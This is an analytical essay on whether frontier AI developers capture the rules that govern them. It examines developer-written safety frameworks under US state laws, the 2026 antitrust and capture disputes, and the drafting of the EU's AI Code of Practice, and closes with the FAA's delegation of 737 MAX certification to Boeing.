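Developers have left similar gaps in the laws they propose. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for governing frontier AI, including a federal law that would override state laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, says that OpenAI specified this override far more fully than the methods of measurement, the definitions of thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. It adds that everything else in the plan depends on those missing parts, and that policymakers would have to do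 much of the work of building them. Leaving the thresholds to officials can be read in OpenAI's favour, since the company has not written them itself. But officials who lack the expertise to fill the gaps may well borrow the developer's answers.

Employees can limit a company's discretion because they know what its promises were supposed to mean and the best researchers can easily find another job. Amodei says that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.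 A resignation can also attract public attention. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all", and that a wave of warnings from industry leaders followed.

This pressure probably works best on practices that have a name and that job candidates can compare between companies. Few candidates will turn down an offer because of how a framework defines a "material" increase in performance. Senior employees also feel competitive pressure. In July 2026, high-ranking staff from several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort instead.

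The law gives developers another reason to be vague, because California's Attorney General can penalise a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. Birch, the other invented developer, promised 30 days of outside testing. Suppose it had expected a one-in-five chance of having to cut the testing short, and that breaking the promise would cost $20 million in penalties, legal fees and bad publicity. The precise promise would then have an expected cost of $4 million. A promise of "appropriate external testing" would cost almost nothing, because the Attorney General would struggle to show that Birch had broken it. Birch would benefit from naming a number only if the trust it gained from customers, recruits and officials were worth more than $4 million.

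Larger penalties may not solve this problem. If a broken promise cost Birch $200 million, it would have a stronger reason to finish the 30 days of testing, but also a stronger reason to remove the number from its framework, which is much cheaper than delaying a product. Restoring the RAISE Act's original, higher penalties without a minimum standard might therefore make New York's frameworks less specific. The requirement to describe practices "in detail" works against this, but a developer can describe a process at length without committing to any result.

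No official in California has the job of deciding, before an accident, whether a framework is good enough. Defenders can reply that critics can shame a company for a vague framework and that people injured by a model can sue for negligence whatever the framework says, but lawsuits come after the harm.

### How one company's text becomes everyone's standard

A developer's standard can shape the rules for other developers, because legislators short of time and expertise tend to start from a text that already exists. A think-tank executive interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that companies' announcements of their own practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to copy its existing practices so that it avoids new compliance spending while its competitors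 have to catch up. California's decision the following year to make the existing frameworks compulsory fits the staffer's prediction about the form of the law, but it does not prove the motive, since most of the leading developers did not campaign for the bill.

Courts could also spread a company's standards. In a negligence case, the usual practice of similar companies is evidence of what counts as reasonable care. If every major developer used the same light safeguards, a developer accused of carelessness could point to the others. Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and where the law supplies none, the obvious choice is the developer's own framework. The audit will then confirm only that the company follows that framework.

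American courts can hold a company liable even when it followed common industry practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new and available device. A court could likewise find that the safeguards common among AI developers are too light. But radios were cheap and obviously useful, so a judge could easily see that the industry had lagged. With frontier AI, the experts on whether a safeguard was available and effective will often be people who work, or used to work, for a developer.

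Spreading a company's text can also do good by raising the standards of the worst performers. Suppose a careless rival in the earlier example used no safeguards and ran a 5% risk, with an expected harm of $500 million. Requiring light safeguards would reduce society's total to $210 million. Medium safeguards would reduce it to $90 million, but legislators seldom revisit a law soon after passing it. Copying a developer's text therefore helps most when the alternative is no standard, and it does more harm the longer it delays a better one.

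### When the strict rule is the profitable one

A developer may also want a standard that is too strict, as long as its competitors have to meet it too. Suppose a rule requiring strict safeguards would drive a smaller rival out of the market and raise the remaining developer's profit by $150 million. Strict safeguards still cost the developer $101 million in total, so it would come out $49 million ahead, whereas it would lose $30 million with light safeguards. Any extra profit above $71 million would make it prefer the strict rule. The developer gains only because the rule binds its rival, so it has no reason to adopt strict safeguards on its own.

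Before counting the higher prices and lost ideas when a competitor leaves, the strict rule is $20 million worse for society than medium safeguards but $100 million better than light safeguards. A rule that a large developer supports for selfish reasons could therefore be better than no rule, if the loss of competition costs society less than $100 million.

The economist Bruce Yandle described how selfish and sincere supporters of a rule can work together. Baptists in the American South favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers favoured them because they sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers, who can raise their rivals' costs while the advocates supply the moral argument. It notes that the alliance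 need not be cynical, since some people in an industry share the advocates' concerns. It proposes private governance, in which competing private bodies set the rules and lose business if their assurances prove worthless. That would reduce the danger of the state protecting incumbents, but it would give the industry more control over the standards, which is the problem described in the first half of this section.

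Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic was the only major AI company to have publicly backed SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit the entire industry.

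The dispute resumed on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for the leading companies to improve their models more slowly and asked the government for help. Sacks answered the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic already set the pace, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they held out for their preferred regulation instead, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

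Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, published a longer attack on the same day. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, which he calls a cartel. He gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating firms for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, but never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. There were still three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars had become so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

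The European precedent resembles the AI debate because there too an industry cited technical complexity and safety as reasons to relax competition rules. The rating agencies are a weaker comparison because they did not write rules to keep competitors out. In Gomez's own account, the regulator created the barrier. Karadeglia and Lord report that his alternative is for the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry.

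Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that stand to benefit. But Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has invested in Anthropic and still criticises its approach. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI regulation push a 'dangerous' bid for oligopoly*, he says that what Anthropic and OpenAI are pushing for risks creating an oligopoly that controls AI policy. Lonsdale may have other interests, but he would presumably profit if the strategy he criticises worked.

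In a related complaint, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his essay, when the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. They say this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, only to the companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

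The subscribers' case therefore concerns a private agreement between competitors, not rules that only large developers can meet. It could matter a great deal for safety standards that developers write together. A shared standard can remove the disadvantage of being careful, but companies that meet to agree on medium safeguards could just as easily agree on light ones.

The case is at an early stage. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, but no court had certified that class by early October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, a judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No court has yet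 ruled on whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

The accused companies' best reply is that they have asked for exemptions for smaller firms. Amodei's June proposal would require testing only for models above a threshold of computing power. In November he said the law should cover frontier companies and not smaller ones, that states should remain free to demand more than a federal law, and that regulation should not shield companies from civil liability. SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts smaller companies from its main duties. In the example, if the smaller rival is exempt, the developer no longer stands to gain $150 million and goes back to preferring light safeguards. An exemption therefore protects competition but does not solve the original problem. Amodei's proposal addresses that separately, by having outsiders test the models and letting the government block them.

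An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that regulation could keep rivals out, because a single training run can cost a billion dollars and even the strict safeguards in the example would add only 10% to that. The accusation that regulation keeps rivals out is stronger where the burden does not shrink in proportion to a company's size. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. A size threshold also stops exempting a challenger once it grows large enough to threaten the leaders, which is when they would most like to hold it back.

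Size thresholds help companies that release open-weight models least. Anyone can download and modify these models, including by stripping out their refusals, so a rule demanding safeguards that nobody can remove would shut these companies out however much money they had. They are the leaders' most serious low-cost competitors. A Mozilla report from September estimated that the best open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the call for slowing down came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices, although she thought the companies had real safety concerns as well. Removable refusals are a legitimate safety concern, so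 it is hard to tell from a rule's text whether its authors wanted to protect the public or their own prices.

Knowing whether executives are sincere about safety does not help much in judging the rules they propose, because a sincere executive can misjudge how much burden a smaller company can carry and a selfish one can propose a good rule. The journalist Albergotti (2025) replied to Sacks in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", also thinks that many of their views on safety are genuine.

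### What researchers have counted

Two studies have tried to map how AI companies influence policy. For one, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024, when hardly any law on frontier AI was in force. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four people from think tanks in the EU and Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, the interviewer showed the expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

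| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a default standard | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that the result would be weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, the main accusation in the 2026 debate. One of the three thought this was not yet a goal because developers had not yet commercialised their products. That reason is out of date, as Sacks now describes two developers as a duopoly by market share and revenue growth.

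The counts show which channels informed outsiders noticed, but not how often companies used each one or how well it worked. The prepared table may have prompted some answers, and company staff might have described the same meetings differently. The experts also disagreed about the purpose of regulation. They named 14 goals, and although preventing harm was mentioned in 15 of the 17 interviews, no other goal was mentioned in more than seven. Without agreement on what the public interest is, it is difficult to say how far a policy has moved away from it.

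*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and complaining that rules treat companies unfairly. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They had come across 25 of the articles themselves and shared them in a private forum. They sampled the other 75 from Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading or reinterpreting existing laws. In 49 articles they also found a narrative that justified the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

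The numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people labelled each article independently. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a list of mechanisms, but another team might well get different counts.

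The list is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because it includes companies exaggerating their products' abilities even when no official changes a policy as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not seek to measure the extent of capture, but their study shows that reporters regularly describe companies trying to influence AI policy in many different ways.

Neither team measured safety. To learn whether company-written standards make accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare them with publicly written standards for similar models and record how often dangerous behaviour got past the safeguards under each. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the first laws to enforce their frameworks are less than a year old.

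## Did developers weaken the EU's Code of Practice?

The EU's Code of Practice is easier to investigate than most suspected cases of capture. Its drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, so anyone can see which words changed. Campaigners also saw some of the confidential papers in which developers asked for changes.

Article 56 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to encourage codes that show developers how to meet their duties. Under *Recital 116*, part of the Act's preamble, the AI Office could invite every developer to take part, but would consult civil society organisations only "where appropriate". Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

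All developers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

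### What a signature is worth

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

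Each signatory still writes its own safety framework, as developers do under the American state laws. The signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin and decides whether to go ahead with the model. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, but it does not need the Office's approval.

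Unlike California's law, the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore object that a framework is too weak even if the developer follows it fully. Alder, the hypothetical developer with the power-grid threshold, would have to defend that threshold to officials who could reject its reasons.

### Who wrote the Code, and who could speak

The Commission appointed thirteen experts, rather than developers, to write the Code, and they took comments from about 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops, as Kroet reports in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The experts included computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *From Principles to Rules*.

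Developers had their own channel from the start. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists nearly 430 consultation submissions and "responses from the provider workshop" among its sources.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of how the code was drafted. It is based on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. The groups had a reason to choose examples that supported their case, but readers can check many of their claims against the drafts.

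According to the investigation, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part and invited the developers among them to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees.

The other 350 or so organisations had less direct access. In the general meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute or comment in writing, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Sources told the investigators that officials sometimes avoided controversial questions and never circulated the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest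 of Article 19, a rights organisation, said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the chairs' mention of a provider workshop. The European Commission's announcement of the third draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), also refers to "dedicated workshops".

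Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. If fifteen companies were nearly half of those invited to the workshops, developers made up fewer than one in ten of the organisations taking part. Google was therefore right that developers were outnumbered, though they did have closer access, as the campaigners said.

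Separate workshops with developers are also reasonable, because drafters need to know how companies test their models and a plenary with hundreds of listeners is a poor place to find out. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Publishing the minutes would have let the other participants respond to what the developers said.

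The last stage of drafting was the least open. No fourth draft appeared between March and July 2025, and outsiders saw the final changes only when the Code came out. In a June opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

### The consultants

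The Commission also hired three organisations to support the AI Office during the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The investigators found that Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave the firm a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Earlier reporting had said that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. The think tank's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

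These ties matter only as far as the consultants could affect the text. Insiders said the consultants managed communications, prepared meetings and would review or summarise written comments before the drafters used them. A summary can make an objection look marginal, but the investigators gave no example of this happening. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

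In May 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors. Kroet notes in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Ombudsman had already warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to companies with an interest in the relevant market.

### What changed between the drafts

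The drafts differ most on illegal discrimination and copyright. The requirement for outside testing survived, and developers wrote their own frameworks in every version.

| Subject | First or second draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that every signatory had to assess | An example to draw on when listing possible risks | Weaker, although firmer than the third draft |
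| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" before acquiring a dataset | No separate measure | Weaker in the third draft, then gone |
| External evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Kept, in more detail |
| Risk tiers | Set by the developer, on a comparable scale where possible | Set by the developer and measurable | Same author, less comparability |
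| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | None |

The first draft of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of six systemic risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept it, giving the example of automated decision systems that discriminate against large numbers of people. In confidential papers to EU governments, Google and Microsoft then used identical words to argue that it should become an optional risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list headed "other types of risk for potential consideration".

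Corporate Europe Observatory regards the identical wording as proof that the two rivals coordinated. They may instead have copied a trade association's text, which would still be joint lobbying. The first draft already separated compulsory from optional risks, since signatories had to treat six risks as systemic and "may identify" others, although the investigation says that the second draft introduced this split and so gave the companies something to lobby over. The second draft made the optional list slightly firmer by committing signatories to consider it.

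The drafters had a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but an old, simple model can also discriminate against job applicants. The second draft attributed the risk of discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies, rather than its capabilities. The Act deals with discrimination separately, through rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring.

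The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, rejected this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that the Act's preamble acknowledges international approaches that count harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament also wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some of the lawmakers who objected had helped shape the Act, and that they blamed company lobbying and pressure from the Trump administration.

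Supporters of the third draft also argued that it made compliance easy by adopting a safety framework that "many companies are already using". Civil society organisations disputed this in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), arguing that existing industry frameworks were not adequate to comply with the Act. Adopting such frameworks can turn one company's text into everyone's standard. The developers' own frameworks had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a code that starts from them will tend to leave out other risks.

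Discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks in the final chapter. But when signatories compile their list of possible risks, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, and they must describe that process in a report to the AI Office. A developer can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but the Office will see from the report how the developer reached that conclusion.

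The second draft required a developer acquiring a training dataset to seek assurances that the seller had complied with copyright law, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. If it could not get sufficient assurances, it had to examine random samples, but the draft explicitly did not require it to check every work. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft reduced the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

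The copyright chapter of the final Code has five measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, or EPRS (2025). They cover the developer's copyright policy, lawful access to material when crawling the web, respect for authors' refusals, infringing outputs, and complaints. None separately requires developers to check third-party datasets. The campaign group Open Future had warned that the third draft would leave many kinds of data collection, including downloads of pirated books, outside the Code.

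In fairness to developers, the Act requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law and does not mention due diligence on datasets. But a policy that ignores a major source of training data would do little for authors, who often cannot tell whether a developer used their work. Corporate Europe Observatory somewhat overstates another retreat. It contrasts a ban on infringing uses with later "reasonable efforts" to limit infringing outputs, but the second draft had already asked only for "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing protected works.

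The Code's first draft called for independent testing before deployment but left open who would qualify as a tester and when testing might be unnecessary. An anonymous source at a non-profit told the investigators that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though much less than it resisted the copyright rules.

The final chapter is more demanding than the first draft in several respects. Evaluators must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power and time. For most evaluations, the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate. California's law leaves all of this to the developer. After release, a signatory must also give outside evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally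 may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as an earlier one and scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences. This will seldom be true of a developer's most capable new model. The second is when the developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Since the developer decides who is qualified, it could avoid outside evaluation by searching half-heartedly, although its report to the AI Office would show that no outsider had tested the model.

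The second draft said that, where possible, developers should define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" and follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final measure on tiers omits this. Two developers can therefore set different limits on cyberattack risk, and each has to justify only its own. This change drew much less protest than the one on discrimination, but it has more effect on how far developers write the standards that officials use to judge them.

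The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also replaced the second draft's performance indicators with sharper reporting duties. The loss was probably small, since many of the indicators measured paperwork. One set a target for 100% of risk tiers to have either a description of safeguards or a statement that none existed yet.

### What developers could withhold

Developers also had influence because the Code depended on their signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told the investigators, who thought the drafters would concede just enough to get the companies to sign.

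The companies presented their objections as a defence of the law. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Microsoft and Google said its requirements went beyond the scope of the AI Act. Their reading of the Act was plausible on datasets and discrimination. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, but it became public in late April 2025, after the third draft, so the letter itself cannot explain the changes made in March.

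If developers had boycotted the Code, the Commission could have written common rules itself, but it had only a few months before the Act's duties began in August. Developers that refused to sign would still have had to obey the Act, so their threat was mostly political. A boycott could have embarrassed the Commission and left the Code without the companies that mattered most.

### Who signed and who refused

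The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

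A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the law. Meta has to show that it complies in some other adequate way, without relying on a text that the Commission has already accepted. It therefore has more freedom to design its own approach but also more to explain. Its refusal suggests that the final text still constrained developers, although a company might refuse even a mild code to avoid setting a precedent.

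The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties during the first year. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement began in 2026 for new models and begins in 2027 for those already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

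These powers make the wording of the Code more important. Under the Act, the Commission must consider a developer's commitments in a code when it sets a fine. A signatory that carried out the Code's steps can cite them in its defence, which will be easier where the steps are vague. The AI Office can still decide that the signatory did not comply with the Act.

### Who can change the text now

The Commission's control over the Code is in dispute. A member of the European Parliament (MEP) complained that the AI Act requires developers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, while the Code seems to excuse them in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The MEP then complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify its position and to meet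 by 20 March 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

If the Commission is right, it could reject the whole Code but not correct individual clauses, and few officials would reject it over energy reporting alone. Drafters who knew this would have some freedom to depart from the Act on smaller points. The Commission could also approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity across the EU. The Ombudsman asked how the Commission would decide whether to do so.

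The Commission's page on the Code has only the July 2025 text. Signatories have set up a taskforce to apply the Code consistently. Unlike in California, where OpenAI decided for itself what its ambiguous framework meant, the AI Office chairs the discussion, but the other members are the companies that have to comply.

European technical standards may eventually replace the Code, which its first draft called a "bridge" to harmonised standards. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry more legal weight than the Code because the law presumes that a company that follows one meets the duties it covers. Corporate Europe Observatory complains in *Bias baked in* (2025) that corporations dominate the writing of these standards behind closed doors. Its *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts civil society at 9% of JTC21, the committee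 that writes AI standards. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the transparency of AI standard-setting.

Moving from the Code to harmonised standards would increase the risk of capture unless the standards committees changed. The Code had independent chairs and public drafts, and about 1,000 people could comment on it. Standards committees give companies a more direct role in writing the text, and harmonised standards have greater legal force than the Code.

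### How much of this was capture?

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) allege capture in broader terms in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, the most recent academic study of the Code. They compared the AI Act, the Code and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI by reading each text closely and coding passages on eight subjects, such as who is responsible for safety and what counts as a risk. They conclude that the Code makes large companies co-producers of their own regulation and turns ethical questions into documentation. They are right about who does the work under the Code, since signatories write the frameworks and set the criteria for acceptable risk. But comparing finished texts cannot show who caused the wording, or whether different drafters would have chosen another arrangement.

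The removal of the copyright checks comes closest of all the changes to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test of capture. Developers lobbied against the checks, the third draft weakened them, and the final text dropped them, which saved the companies money and reduced their legal risk. It is harder to establish what the public interest was, because the dispute was between two groups of businesses and a legislator might reasonably have wanted cheaper access to data.

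The evidence of industry action is stronger on discrimination, because two companies asked for the same change in the same words and got it. The evidence that this change moved the Code away from the public interest is weaker. The Act provides the kind of baseline Carpenter describes, a statute passed by a legislature, but its definition of systemic risk supports the companies' reading while its preamble supports their critics. The drafters might have made the change for legal reasons alone.

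The rules on external evaluation became more specific despite the industry's resistance, which counts against a general claim of capture. The separate workshops and the consultants' clients are evidence that developers had opportunities to influence the text, but not that they succeeded. If capture occurred, it was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, meaning that the public is still better off with the Code than without it, because signatories face outside testing and an authority that can reject their reasoning.

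The test is hard to apply to the arrangement under which developers write their own frameworks, because it was already in the first draft, so there is no earlier public text to compare it with. The drafters may have chosen it for the reasons that Anderljung and his co-authors gave in 2024. But the drafters had also heard from developers in a workshop before they published that draft, and the workshop's minutes would help show whether the companies had asked for this arrangement.

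## What happened when aircraft makers and banks did part of the regulator's work?

The laws that enforce AI developers' frameworks are too new to have a safety record. Aircraft makers and large banks have done part of their regulators' work for much longer. Aircraft makers' employees certify that designs meet government rules, and banks estimate the risks that determine how much capital they must hold. Both industries had public standards, so investigators could later measure how far the companies' judgements had drifted from them.

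### How Boeing's employees came to act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency, and it has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises whole companies to do this work. An authorised manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the rules. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing's staff in this role were called authorised representatives.

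Delegation saves FAA staff time and draws on engineers who know the product, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything critical to safety or "new and novel" for itself, so a manufacturer's description of a system affected who would examine it.

Boeing's share of the certification work on the 737 MAX grew as the project went on. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. In February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff and other aviation workers warned that a company facing large financial incentives would not always make the right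 finding, and that to assume otherwise "contradicts human nature".

### How Boeing described the MAX's new software

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737 and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep manoeuvres the new engines tended to push the nose up further, which could make the aircraft stall. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

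In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called speed trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting MCAS as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing also had a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots of the previous model to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

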